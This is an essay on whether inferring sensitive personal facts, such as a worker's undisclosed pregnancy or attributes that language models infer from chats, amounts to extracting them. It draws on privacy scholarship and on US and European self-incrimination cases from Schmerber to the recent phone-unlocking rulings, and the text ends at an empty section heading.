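# Should Inferring Sensitive Facts About a Person Count as Extracting Them?

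## What separates inferring a fact from extracting it

Inferring a fact about a person means reaching a belief about it from other facts, when nobody has stated it or observed it directly. Suppose a worker is pregnant and has not told her employer. Her office calendar shows a morning blocked out every four weeks, and her orders on the company's lunch account no longer include sushi or soft cheese. Her manager puts these together and concludes that she is pregnant. He has learned a fact she was keeping to herself, without asking her anything or looking at records he had no right to see.

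Extraction is getting a fact from a person, or from something that holds it for them, without their free consent. Most protections against prying are protections against extraction. People may refuse to answer, keep a letter sealed or decline to sign a form. The manager's inference bypasses all of these protections. If inference is a separate act that they don't cover, they protect people much less than they seem to, but if it is just another form of extraction, much ordinary noticing and thinking becomes an offence. Neither result is attractive, and the debate is about the positions between them.

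### Four ways of learning a fact

The manager could have learned of the pregnancy in four ways: the worker could have told him; he could have observed it, once it showed; he could have taken a record of it, for example by reading a letter from her clinic; or he could have inferred it, as he did. Telling counts as extraction only when someone forces or tricks the person into it, while taking a record counts whenever the person has not agreed. People mostly put up with being observed, since nobody can walk through an office and forbid the others to look.

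An inferred fact is not stated anywhere in the material. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum (2019) illustrates this with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest has told people that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. At a party, a man mentions that he was the first person to confess to that priest. Any guest who has heard both remarks knows that the man is the murderer, though neither remark alone identifies him as one.

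European regulators draw nearly the same lines. The 2017 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, distinguish between data that people provide (answers to a questionnaire), data that others observe about them (location from an app) and data that someone derives or infers (a credit score). The guidelines describe inferred data as "new" personal data, which the person did not provide. It is new to whoever holds it, but the pregnant worker already knew the fact and may well feel that someone has taken it from her.

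Sometimes the inferred fact is new to the person too. In *From Defense to Advocacy*, Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) call the attributes that algorithms have found but the person does not know about the "Blind Self". Examples include a risk of addiction or bankruptcy. The comparison with extraction is weaker here, because nobody can extract from a person a fact that the person never knew. If such an inference is objectionable, the reason cannot be that it overrode the person's refusal to disclose the fact.

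The lines between the four also blur in practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the US ban on pregnancy discrimination at work. Its *Enforcement Guidance on Pregnancy Discrimination and Related Issues* (2015) accepts that an employer may know of a pregnancy without an announcement, through office gossip or because it is obvious. How obvious it is varies by woman and by month. A coworker might infer a pregnancy from a loose sweater early on and plainly see it by the eighth month, but no one could name the week when inferring became seeing.

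### What consent to share data covers

Privacy law in much of the world relies on notice and consent. An organisation states what data it collects and why, and the person accepts, or at least does not opt out. The result is permitted data, which the person agreed to share or the holder may lawfully use. The calendar and the lunch orders are permitted data. So far as the worker agreed to anything, she agreed to let her manager see when she is busy and to let the company pay for her lunch.

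Security rules do not fill the gap, because they control who can access data but do little to limit what an authorised reader infers from it. Wei and colleagues give the example of an online shop that guards its purchase records well. Encryption and access controls keep hackers out, but they cannot stop the shop's own model, which is authorised to read the records, from inferring that a customer is pregnant. Wei and colleagues argue that the law regulates inference only weakly, because legislators designed it around discrete records and visible acts of collection. Some laws do address inference to a degree, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has provisions on profiling.

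The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, describes two problems that follow. One is that a notice lists the data an organisation collects but not the data it infers, so a person who consents to the list has consented to much less than what the organisation ends up knowing. Solove calls such consent "a farce", whether people give it by opting in or by failing to opt out.

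A company might respond by writing a broader notice. Zoom tried this in 2023, with terms under which users agreed to the use of certain data "for any purpose", but backed down when the public noticed. In his earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), Solove likens such broad consent to a blank check, which seems right. If the worker had signed a form letting her employer use the lunch data however he liked, she still would not have agreed, in any sense that should count, to his finding out that she is pregnant. Solove also points out that rules limiting organisations to collecting only the data they need become "somewhat illusory" if the organisations can generate the rest.

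The other problem, which better notices would not solve, is that sensitive facts can be inferred from ordinary data. Many laws give extra protection to sensitive attributes, traits such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political belief whose exposure can do special harm. But what people eat and wear can reveal their religion, what they watch can reveal their politics, and what they buy can reveal an illness. Solove's main example is the retailer Target, which used purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins to identify pregnant customers. Three months of lunch orders may be health data even though no single order is. If a law treats all data that reveals a sensitive attribute as sensitive, hardly any ordinary data is left; one overview that Solove cites, of 327 inference studies, lists traits from age and income to religion and health. If the law covers only the listed categories,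 anyone with enough other data can still infer the protected traits.

### Judging by method, by fact and by use

In the pregnant worker's case, whether the manager did wrong depends on whether we judge him by how he got his evidence, which fact he learned, or what he does with that fact.

Judging by method means deciding whether an inference is acceptable by how its evidence was obtained. By this standard, the manager did nothing wrong, since the calendar and the lunch account were open to him, but reading the letter from her clinic would have been wrong. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act has a rule of this type. With some exceptions, an employer may not "request, require, or purchase" genetic information about an employee or a family member. All three verbs describe ways of getting information from someone, and their ordinary meaning does not include inferring it. Rules like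 this have the advantage of being clear in advance and leaving people free to think, but a clever enough reader of permitted data can learn everything the rule was meant to protect. *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* cites the Act while arguing that the law must stop inferred data from serving as an "end-run" around limits on confidential data.

Judging by fact puts certain facts off limits however anyone learns them. Pregnancy is a matter of health and the worker had chosen not to disclose it, so the manager should not have gone looking, even if he looked only at lunches. Solove comes close to this position, holding that it does not matter to the individual whether an organisation gathered a piece of data or generated it, and that the law should treat both alike. But this standard also condemns a colleague with three children who recognises the signs across a meeting table, though she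 could hardly have helped it. Inferring such facts can also be good. Doctors infer heart disease from blood pressure and cholesterol, and patients are glad of it. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of work by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, Ohm (2021) credits her with conceding that inference can be both harm and science, and calls it a challenge to prevent the harm while permitting the science. The objection about the colleague is weaker, though, when an organisation makes the inference, because it can decide not to run the analysis.

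Judging by use means waiting to see what the manager does with the fact. If he quietly plans cover for the worker's leave, there may be nothing to object to, but if he denies her a bonus, there is. American law on pregnancy at work leans heavily this way. Federal law does not forbid an employer to ask a worker whether she is pregnant, though the EEOC discourages the question, but it does forbid treating her worse because she is. The agency's guidance gives a similar example. Germaine keeps her pregnancy quiet for fear of losing a bonus, and at three months her supervisor tells her that she will not get it. The EEOC finds no reasonable cause to believe that the people who made the decision discriminated, because they did not know she was pregnant. If the supervisor had worked it out from her lunches, Germaine would presumably have a case, provided she could prove what he was thinking. Judging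 by use is weakest here, because a question has a witness and a request for a file leaves a trace, but an inference may leave neither. A use standard also doesn't cover the manager who does nothing with the fact, although the worker has lost the choice of when he would learn it.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes a benchmark for privacy, contextual integrity, that considers more than any one of these standards. It holds that privacy is information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. The aim is not secrecy, since a patient's symptoms ought to flow to the doctor. A full norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or under a warrant. A flow that breaks an established norm is presumed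 wrong. One then weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting itself. For example, leaks can undermine medical care because patients who fear them may lie to their doctors or stay away.

Nissenbaum's theory treats pregnancy as a different type of information from the shopping data used to infer it, with its own norms. However sound the inference, its soundness has no bearing on whether the recipient should have the information. Companies commonly assume instead that if they may hold the raw data, they may hold whatever follows from it, and so they apply the relaxed norms for vitamins and toiletries to pregnancy as well. Nissenbaum compares this to fertiliser bombs, which nobody defends on the ground that the ingredients are harmless. In the office, it is unremarkable for a manager to see a calendar entry, but if he learns of a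 worker's pregnancy by any route except her own announcement, that probably breaks a norm, and any exception has to be justified on its merits.

The theory accommodates the three standards more than it replaces them. The type of information corresponds to judging by fact, and the transmission principle covers much of what judging by method covers. Use is not among the theory's five parameters, though the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add it, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. A harder problem is that the theory starts from settled norms. Nissenbaum admits that a new practice may not have any. In that case, one must weigh interests and purposes without a starting point.

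### Why the question matters for AI

Few managers would study lunch orders, because it takes curiosity and an afternoon's work. Language models make such inferences possible without either. Researchers were predicting private traits from people's writing and digital records long before these models existed, but *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that the models make the predictions more accurate and possible at scale, from images as well as text. Everyday conversations with chatbots provide plenty of material. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalisation and an emerging privacy risk, so a developer cannot switch it off without weakening the personalisation that users like.

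The person concerned often has not asked for these inferences. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prints a prompt, used in the research, for listing a user's attributes from a conversation transcript. The prompt is headed "Attribute Extraction", though much of what it calls for is inference. It encourages inference even where an attribute is only implied, asks for as many attributes as possible, and provides a confidence scale whose lowest band, from 0.1 to 0.29, is for guesses that are "very speculative but plausible". Someone who wanted halal recipes could have their religion listed with a confidence score. Some of the guesses will be wrong, and a wrong guess can also do harm if somebody acts on it. Nor could the user easily have agreed beforehand. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, observes that even developers may not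 know what their models' powers of inference will later be used for. Developers who don't know about these uses cannot describe them in a notice.

Some of the most careful reasoning about when inferring a fact amounts to taking it comes from American constitutional law. Under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, police needed a warrant for the location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The amendment does not stop a private employer from reading a calendar or govern a company's model that profiles its customers, but the legal reasoning is still relevant to those cases. Judges have had to explain why the state may draw blood from a suspect who objects but may not make him answer a question. Their explanation is that blood is physical evidence, while an answer is testimonial, meaning a communication by which a person discloses something.

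## Blood tests and the sixth-birthday question: testimony and physical evidence in US law

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". This privilege against self-incrimination applies only when three conditions are met. The person must be compelled, for example by a court order backed by the threat of prison or by the pressure of police questioning in custody. What they give up must be incriminating, meaning that it could help convict them or lead to evidence that would. It must also be testimony, such as an answer to a question, rather than physical evidence, such as a blood sample.

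The privilege does not apply if any one of these is missing. A burglar who boasts to a friend has given incriminating testimony, but nobody forced him to. A suspect who is fingerprinted over his protests supplies incriminating evidence under compulsion, but he tells the police nothing. A witness to whom prosecutors have granted immunity has to answer their questions, because they can no longer use the answers to convict him. Judges have worked out when an inference is allowed mostly by arguing over what counts as testimony.

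### Schmerber's blood

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schmerber v. California* (1966). On 12 November 1964, Armando Schmerber left a Los Angeles bowling alley where he had been drinking, and his car skidded into a tree. A police officer smelled liquor on his breath and saw his bloodshot eyes. The officer later arrested him at the hospital and told him he could remain silent. Schmerber refused a blood test on his lawyer's advice, but the officer had a doctor take the blood. The analysis indicated that Schmerber was drunk, and a court convicted him.

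The justices upheld the conviction five to four. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that the officer had compelled Schmerber and that the alcohol in his blood was evidence of guilt, but found that the evidence was not testimony. Schmerber's participation, "except as a donor, was irrelevant to the results of the test", which depended on chemistry alone. Nine years earlier, in *Breithaupt v. Abram*, the Court had considered a blood test that a doctor was able to perform on a driver who was unconscious.

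Brennan built on *Holt v. United States* (1910), in which the accused had to put on a blouse to show that it fitted him. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had allowed this, reasoning that forbidding it would also prevent a jury from comparing a prisoner's face with a photograph. By 1966 courts usually let the police take a suspect's fingerprints and measurements, or make him stand, walk or speak so that a witness could identify him. But Brennan counted a nod as testimony just as much as a spoken word. So whether or not the suspect speaks, evidence is testimonial if he communicates something by it and physical if other people merely examine him.

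The privilege exists partly so that the state will build its case "by its own independent labors" and respect "the inviolability of the human personality". Sticking a needle into a man who objects offends both ideals, at least on one reading of them. Brennan acknowledged that Schmerber might have won if the privilege reached as far as the values behind it, but he wrote for the majority that courts had never given it that scope. That history explains where the law draws the line but doesn't show that the line is in the right place.

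Justice Hugo Black, in a dissent that William Douglas joined, thought the distinction was a verbal trick. He argued that the whole purpose of taking the blood was to let somebody tell a jury that Schmerber was drunk, so the blood was as communicative as any document. At the time the Court still held that the state could not make a man produce his incriminating papers, and Black found it "a strange hierarchy of values" that protected the papers and not the blood. Brennan replied in a footnote that all evidence communicates something to a jury, but that the amendment concerns only what the accused communicates. Brennan has the stronger argument. If a fact about a person became that person's testimony whenever somebody else could interpret it, the jury in Holmes's example could not look at the prisoner's face, and almost every inference about a person would count as using their testimony.

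The other dissents objected more to taking blood by force than to what the police learned from it. Douglas called forcible blood-letting as clear an invasion of privacy as anyone could imagine, and Abe Fortas, who also thought that the privilege applied, called it an act of violence. Chief Justice Earl Warren stood by his earlier dissent in *Breithaupt*. The majority treated the blood test as a search under the Fourth Amendment and found it reasonable on the facts. The police did extract Schmerber's blood, but the Fifth Amendment bars the state only from extracting communications.

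Brennan also admitted that some cases would be hard to classify, and gave the lie detector as an example. It measures changes in the body during questioning, so its output looks like physical evidence. But the examiner wants to know what the suspect believes, and the test may in substance draw out a testimonial response. Brennan wrote that judging guilt from bodily responses, "whether willed or not", would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". The case involved no lie detector, so this remark decided nothing, but it is the closest the opinion comes to treating an inference from the body as equivalent to a forced answer. There is a good reason to treat the lie detector differently from the blood test, because the alcohol was in Schmerber's blood whether or not anybody spoke to him, whereas a lie detector records a suspect's reaction to a question.

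### What makes a communication testimonial

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a definition of testimony in *Doe v. United States* (1988). A grand jury was investigating a man, called John Doe in court papers, over suspected fraud with oil cargoes and unreported income. Banks in the Cayman Islands and Bermuda refused to release his records without his consent, so prosecutors asked a court to order him to sign a consent form. The form directed any bank at which he "may" have an account to hand over its records.

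Doe argued that any statement the government wants for its content is testimony. The justices disagreed, eight to one, holding that a testimonial communication must "explicitly or implicitly, relate a factual assertion or disclose information". Prosecutors had drafted the form as a hypothetical, so signing it admitted nothing, not even that the signer had an account. A footnote explains that the state may compel a suspect to serve as evidence but not to disclose facts that are evidence or lead to it. Because of the word "implicitly", acts can also be testimonial. For example, someone who produces papers on demand may admit to having them by doing so.

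Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought the state was making Doe use his mind against himself. He agreed that the state might be allowed to force a man to surrender the key to a strongbox, but not to reveal the combination to his wall safe. The majority accepted the comparison but said that signing the form was more like handing over the key.

It is odd for a court to order a man to consent. The government of the Cayman Islands told the justices that, under its law, a signature given under threat of contempt was not consent. The majority replied that this had no bearing on the privilege against self-incrimination. That is correct as far as it goes, and it shows that the privilege has little to do with consent. A forced signature can be worthless as permission without violating the privilege, so long as the person who signs discloses nothing.

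*Doe* also restates a rule under which the legal standing of an inference depends on the evidence behind it. When prosecutors compel testimony by granting immunity, they may not use the testimony or any evidence "derived directly and indirectly therefrom". Suppose a witness with immunity says where he was on Tuesday, and a detective works out from this where the money is. Prosecutors can't use the money against him. They could if the detective had worked it out from mud on the man's boots instead.

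### The date of a sixth birthday

In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these ideas to a drunk driver who had supplied both kinds of evidence within a few minutes. Early on 30 November 1986, a patrol officer found Inocencio Muniz parked on the shoulder of a highway, smelling of alcohol, and told him to stay there until his condition improved. Muniz promised to, but drove off as the officer walked back to the patrol car. The officer caught up with him, gave him three roadside sobriety tests, which he performed badly, and arrested him.

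The police filmed Muniz at the booking centre. An officer asked for his name, address, height, weight, eye colour, date of birth and age, and he stumbled over the address and the age. The officer then asked whether he knew the date of his sixth birthday. Muniz mumbled something, and when the officer repeated the question he said, "No, I don't." Because nobody had yet warned him that he could remain silent, a court had to exclude any testimonial answer that police questioning had drawn from him, but it could admit physical evidence. The trial judge watched the film with sound and convicted him. A Pennsylvania appeals court then ruled the whole soundtrack inadmissible.

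Brennan, again writing for the majority, first considered Muniz's slurred speech. It was incriminating, but it showed only that he had poor control of his tongue and mouth. The police may make a suspect read a transcript aloud so that they can study the sound of his voice, and by the same reasoning a slur is physical evidence even when it comes in an answer. Eight of the nine justices agreed.

The content of Muniz's birthday answer was also incriminating. A sober man who knows his date of birth can give the date of his sixth birthday, so a judge could infer from "No, I don't" that Muniz's mind was confused. Pennsylvania argued that this was also a physical fact, because the inference was about how his brain was functioning and the brain is as much a part of the body as blood is.

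Brennan replied that what mattered was whether the inference was "drawn from a testimonial act or from physical evidence", not whether confusion was a physical condition. He used Schmerber's case as an example. The police could draw Schmerber's blood and infer that he was drunk. If they had instead asked him whether his blood contained a lot of alcohol and he had said yes, his answer would have been testimony, even though they would have used it to reach the same conclusion.

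To show that the birthday answer was testimonial, Brennan went back to the Star Chamber, the English court that put suspects on oath and questioned them about offences nobody had yet charged. A suspect there had to convict himself, commit perjury or be punished for silence, which American judges call the "cruel trilemma". In Brennan's view, Muniz faced a modern version. The pressure of custody ruled out silence, admitting that he did not know was incriminating, and a wrong guess would have been both untrue and incriminating. Whenever a question requires a suspect to assert a fact or a belief, the answer has a testimonial component. Five justices held that the trial court should have excluded Muniz's answer to the birthday question.

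Pennsylvania protested that it had no interest in when Muniz turned six. Brennan accepted this but wrote that the state was interested in what Muniz would say. The majority compared the case with *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), in which a psychiatrist interviewed a defendant facing the death penalty and predicted that he would be dangerous in future. The psychiatrist used what the man said, and what he left out, to infer what sort of person he was, not to check his story, and the Court held that the privilege covered the interview. The most useful point in *Muniz* for judging inferences in general may be that an answer can be testimony even when the listener doesn't care whether it is true and only wants to learn something about the speaker that he never meant to reveal.

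Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the four who dissented on the birthday question. He argued that Muniz would no more have felt driven to invent a date than a man who cannot read an eye chart feels driven to invent letters. In his view, the police had only given Muniz a simple arithmetic problem. He reasoned that if they could make Muniz walk a line to test his physical coordination, they could also make him speak to test his mental coordination, just as they could take a man's blood to see how much alcohol had affected it.

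Rehnquist is persuasive about the trilemma. Muniz probably did not consider lying about his sixth birthday, and his booking in Pennsylvania seems to have little in common with a Star Chamber interrogation. The comparison with the blood test is less convincing, because the police could measure Schmerber's alcohol without learning what he thought about anything, but could test Muniz's arithmetic only by getting him to report what he knew. The eye chart is hard to classify because it resembles both tests, and the majority did not really answer that example. Stevens joined Rehnquist here, although in *Doe* he had wanted more protection for the mind than anyone else on the Court. His vote suggests that the line between testimony and physical evidence is not obvious even to people who care about it.

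The justices also disagreed about Muniz's answers to the seven ordinary questions. Four of the majority would have admitted them under an exception for routine booking questions. Rehnquist and the three justices who joined him would have admitted them because they were not testimonial. Only Thurgood Marshall would have excluded them, noting that Muniz had first got his own age wrong and could not give his address without looking at his licence. The Court also admitted the remarks Muniz made during the sobriety and breath-test procedures, because no question from the police had prompted them.

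*Muniz* is one of the clearest cases of judging by method. The slur and the birthday answer both indicated that Muniz was drunk, and the prosecution wanted both for the same use, so they differed only in how they revealed his drunkenness. A rule protecting that fact would have excluded all the evidence of it, and a rule about use would have treated the two alike. Judging by method did Muniz little good, since the prosecution could still use his slurred speech, swaying, jerking eyes and volunteered remarks.

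### Inferring something from a refusal

Jurors may infer guilt from a defendant's silence, reasoning that an innocent person would have explained himself. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped courts from inviting jurors to draw that inference. Griffin was on trial for the murder of a woman, and witnesses had seen him with her on the evening of her death. He did not testify about his guilt. The judge told the jury that he had a right not to, but that they could hold it against him. The Court held that such comment, whether from a judge or a prosecutor, was "a penalty imposed by courts for exercising a constitutional privilege".

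Supreme Court Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White dissented. They thought the word "compelled" did not apply, because nobody had made Griffin speak and any pressure he felt came from his own choice not to testify rather than from the judge's comments on it. This is a fair reading of the word, but under it a sensible defendant might be afraid to use the right to silence. The majority also borrowed an older argument that silence is a poor sign of guilt, since not everyone, "however honest", would willingly take the witness stand. Unlike the rules about blood and birthdays, *Griffin* restricts an inference itself and not the gathering of evidence for it. But it covers only what judges and lawyers say aloud, so a juror who privately infers guilt from a defendant's silence breaks no enforceable rule.

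The Court reached the opposite result in *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983). Two officers stopped Neville after he drove past a stop sign, and he staggered as he got out and fell against the car. They asked him three times to take a blood test. He refused, saying, "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." South Dakota law allowed drivers to refuse, but they could lose their licence for a year, and prosecutors could tell the jury about the refusal.

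The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of refusals as evidence, and the two dissenters objected only that it had no jurisdiction. Some state courts had reasoned that refusing is a physical act, like running away. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor found this somewhat persuasive but did not rely on it, because refusals range from doing nothing, through a shake of the head, to a speech like Neville's. She relied instead on the absence of compulsion. Under *Schmerber*, the state could take the blood by force, so also letting the driver refuse could not make its conduct any worse, even if refusing carried a penalty. Nor was South Dakota trying to trap people into refusing, because a positive test would have been much stronger evidence. Unlike Griffin's constitutional right to keep silent, Neville's right to refuse was only "a matter of grace" from the state legislature.

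Together, the two cases give a usable rule for withheld data, which is that others may hold a person's refusal against them only if the person had no right to refuse. Suppose the pregnant worker's employer sends round a health questionnaire, promises that every question is optional, and then notices that she alone has skipped the one about pregnancy. By *Griffin*'s reasoning, the employer should infer nothing from the blank, because an option to withhold the answer is useless if using it reveals the answer. Now suppose that a delivery firm may lawfully require trackers in its vans, but lets drivers switch them off on condition that it treats the missing hours with suspicion. *Neville* supports the firm, because it didn't have to let drivers switch the trackers off at all.

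Many real cases fall between these. A car insurer may offer a discount to customers who share their driving data but cannot take the data from those who decline. As more careful drivers sign up, those who decline begin to look careless, whatever their reasons. The customer has a right to refuse, as Griffin had, but no right to the discount, and neither case settles how much the insurer may conclude. *Griffin*'s older point about honest people applies here too. Neville told the police why he was refusing, but most people who withhold their data give no reason, and a dislike of surveillance is at least as likely a reason as bad driving.

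*Neville* also rests on the premise that the police could have taken the blood anyway, but that premise has weakened. In 2013 the Court held that police sometimes need a warrant even though alcohol fades from the blood. A driver who insists on a warrant is arguably exercising a right, so some refusals look more like Griffin's silence than they did in 1983.

### Material that exists anyway

European law draws a similar line in different words. British law had obliged Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, to answer government inspectors, and prosecutors then used his answers at his trial on fraud and conspiracy charges. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right to a fair trial. The court reasoned that the right not to incriminate oneself is mainly about respecting a suspect's will to remain silent, and that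 it does not cover material the state obtains by compulsion but which exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant, or breath, blood and tissue samples.

This test gives much the same results when applied to the American cases. The alcohol in Schmerber's blood existed whatever he wanted, whereas the words "No, I don't" did not exist until Muniz said them. The European wording is easier to apply to stored data because it focuses on whether the material already existed. But it is ambiguous about material that people create willingly and the state takes later. A diary exists because its author chose to write it, but once written, it exists whether or not the author wants the police to read it. The judges' own example of documents obtained under a warrant implies that the test concerns the suspect's will when the state demands the material. On that reading,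 almost everything people have already written, bought or posted falls outside the protection, and so does whatever can be inferred from it.

On both sides of the Atlantic, the law protects people from being forced to accuse themselves. The wrong lies in making someone choose between incriminating themselves, lying and being punished for silence. A person whose secret someone else infers from permitted data never faces that choice. The pregnant worker did not have to lie to her manager or defy him, because he never asked her. That spared her the indignity of being made to testify against herself, but it also took away her one chance to refuse.

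The distinction therefore doesn't protect her, and it wouldn't even if her employer were the police, because nobody compelled her to order lunch. It also doesn't settle what to do when a physical examination amounts to questioning. Brennan raised this problem about lie detectors in 1966, and judges and scholars now face it with phones that unlock with a thumbprint and scanners that measure brain activity.

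## Unlocking a phone by thumb and reading a brain: evidence of what a person knows

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Doe* that an act can be testimony if it implies a statement. Judges first worked out which acts qualify in disputes over paper documents such as tax records and office files. Lower courts have since applied the same reasoning to locked phones, and legal scholars are now trying to apply it to machines that measure brain activity.

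### Handing over a document as a statement

In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the tax authorities demanded working papers that taxpayers under investigation had obtained from their accountants and given to their lawyers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination did not cover the papers' contents, since nobody had been forced to write them. But it recognised that producing a document on demand can communicate something, whatever the document contains, a principle lawyers call the act-of-production doctrine. For example, if a man obeys an investigator's order to hand over the ledger for his second business, he admits that the ledger exists, that he has it, and that he believes it is the one the investigator means.

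The taxpayers still lost, because the government would learn almost nothing from their handing over the papers. It already knew that the papers existed and who had them, and the taxpayers could not vouch for papers they had not written. The justices called the existence and location of the papers a "foregone conclusion" and treated compliance as surrender rather than testimony. To use the exception that grew out of this ruling, prosecutors must show they already know that the evidence exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *De Legé v. the Netherlands*, where a taxpayer had to produce existing documents that the authorities already knew about.

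Spoken confessions have no such exception. Police with five eyewitnesses are still not allowed to force a suspect to confess, even if his confession would add little. The difference makes some sense when the state wants the papers and the admission is only a by-product, but it is harder to defend when the admission is valuable in itself.

In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), prosecutors demanded 11 categories of documents from Webster Hubbell and gave him immunity for producing them. He delivered 13,120 pages and confirmed that these were all he had. The prosecutors then used the contents to charge him with tax offences and fraud. The Supreme Court held that they could not use the documents this way, because Hubbell had needed to make extensive use of "the contents of his own mind" to find and sort them, and the government had not known that they existed or where they were. Justice Stevens,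 writing for the majority, returned to the comparison between a strongbox and a wall safe that had failed to persuade his colleagues in *Doe*. He wrote that assembling the documents was like telling an inquisitor the combination to a safe, not like surrendering a key.

It is unclear what prosecutors must already know about a phone for the foregone conclusion exception to apply. They will usually win if they need only know that the suspect can open it, because somebody will have seen him using it, but they will usually lose if they need to know what is on it. A chart of rulings from the law firm Barclay Damon includes two from 2019 on fingerprint and face unlocking, in which one federal judge in northern California applied the exception and another refused to. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* describes an earlier case in which a man refused to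 decrypt his laptops and five external hard drives for a grand jury. A trial judge held him in contempt, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the order. It held that decrypting the drives would be testimony, and that the immunity offered would still have let prosecutors use whatever they found. According to the criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL, courts have disagreed even about whether telling the police a password is testimonial.

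### Payne's thumb and Schwartz's thumb

In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a search of Jeremy Payne's phone. Payne was on parole in California when two highway patrol officers stopped his car in November 2021 over its tinted windows. One of them asked whether he had a phone, and Payne said that it was green and in the driver's door. When the officer asked for the passcode, Payne said that the phone wasn't his. Payne was handcuffed in the back of a patrol car when, in the version of events the government accepted for the appeal, the officer grabbed his thumb and used it to unlock the phone. The phone contained a three-hour-old video of a room with cash, bags of blue pills and a money-counting machine. It also had a map with a pin in Palm Desert, where police later found fentanyl.

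The government barely disputed that the officer had compelled Payne and that the result incriminated him, so the appeal depended on whether the unlocking was testimonial. The judges held that it was not. It required no "cognitive exertion", since the officer could have done the same to an unconscious man, so they classed it with blood draws and fingerprinting. In their view, protection depends on whether the suspect has to divulge the contents of his mind. They rejected as a fallacy the argument, made by defendants in Payne's position, that a thumb which replaces a passcode deserves the same protection because it has the same result.

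Payne also argued that opening the phone had confirmed it was his. The judges replied that he was confusing an incriminating fact with a statement. If a suspect's thumb matches a print on a murder weapon, the match incriminates him even though he has said nothing. They added that a phone can store several people's prints, so opening one does not prove that every photo on it belongs to the person who opened it. The case would have been more like Hubbell's if the officers had made Payne search the phone himself and pick out the videos of drug dealing.

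Nine months later, in *United States v. Jeffrey Brown* (2025), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. The phone belonged to Brown's co-defendant, Peter Schwartz, whom the FBI had arrested after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An agent found the phone in Schwartz's bedroom and asked him for the password. Schwartz offered three, none of which worked, and the agent later got him to open it with his thumb. The agent could not remember how, but the government conceded that it had compelled Schwartz, and the judges assumed that he had opened the phone because the agent ordered him to. Jurors later saw a text message in which Schwartz wrote that he had thrown the first chair at the police.

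The judges held that by obeying, Schwartz had expressed the thoughts that he knew how to open the phone, that he had control over it, and that the print of this finger was its password. If the agent had made him say so aloud, his words would plainly have been testimony, and the judges saw no reason to treat his thumb differently. They compared unlocking the phone to responding to a lie detector, the example that had worried Justice Brennan in *Schmerber*. On their account, a racing heart is the physical form of a thought such as "what I said is false".

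The judges also reasoned that blood and handwriting samples reveal nothing until someone analyses the blood or compares the handwriting with another sample, whereas an observer needs no further information to understand an opened phone. This is the weakest part of the opinion. Nobody needed a laboratory to understand Muniz's slurred speech, yet eight justices counted it as physical evidence. A lie detector's chart is also meaningless until an examiner compares the responses to different questions, so by this reasoning it would be physical evidence too, contrary to the comparison the judges had just made.

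The D.C. Circuit said its ruling was consistent with the earlier one, because the Ninth Circuit had warned that the outcome might have been different if the officer had made Payne choose the finger himself. This distinction has some merit. Phones typically stop accepting fingerprints after a few failed attempts, so an officer guessing among ten fingers may well fail, and a suspect who offers the right one has told him something. But only the choice of finger depended on what Schwartz knew. Most of what the judges found in his act would have been just as plain if the agent had grabbed his thumb. The phone would still have opened, and anyone watching would have inferred that Schwartz had access to it from the physical fact that it had his print on file.

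Together, the two rulings give the police a reason to use force instead of giving orders. That does little to protect a suspect's dignity, though the same could be said of *Schmerber*.

The judges sent Schwartz's case back to the trial court to decide which of his convictions survived, but a pardon from President Trump ended the proceedings, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The Supreme Court had declined to hear Payne's appeal in 2024, before the conflicting ruling in Schwartz's case. In March 2025, according to the Federalist Society article, an Army appeals court found the reasoning in Schwartz's favour persuasive when it upheld the exclusion of evidence from a phone that Army investigators had seized.

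The New York Appellate Division's *People v. Manganiello* (2025) took the same side that June. Investigators with a warrant had taken a phone from Spencer Manganiello's hand, handcuffed him and told him that the warrant required him to unlock it. He unlocked it with his finger, and they found more than 100 videos of child sexual abuse. The court distinguished Payne's case because Payne had already identified the phone as his, whereas Manganiello had conceded nothing. It did not discuss whether his ownership was a foregone conclusion, although the investigators had just taken the phone from him. It also did not decide whether the officers could have pressed his finger to the phone by force, as the warrant allowed.

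So one court stressed who chose the finger, and another stressed whether the police already knew whose phone it was. These two factors can easily lead to different results. Suppose officers find a phone on a table with four people sitting round it, and press each person's thumb to it until it opens. None of the four chose a finger, but the police have learned whose phone it is. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, this is like comparing four people's prints with a print on a gun, but the New York judges might well disagree.

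### From a brain signal to a claim about the mind

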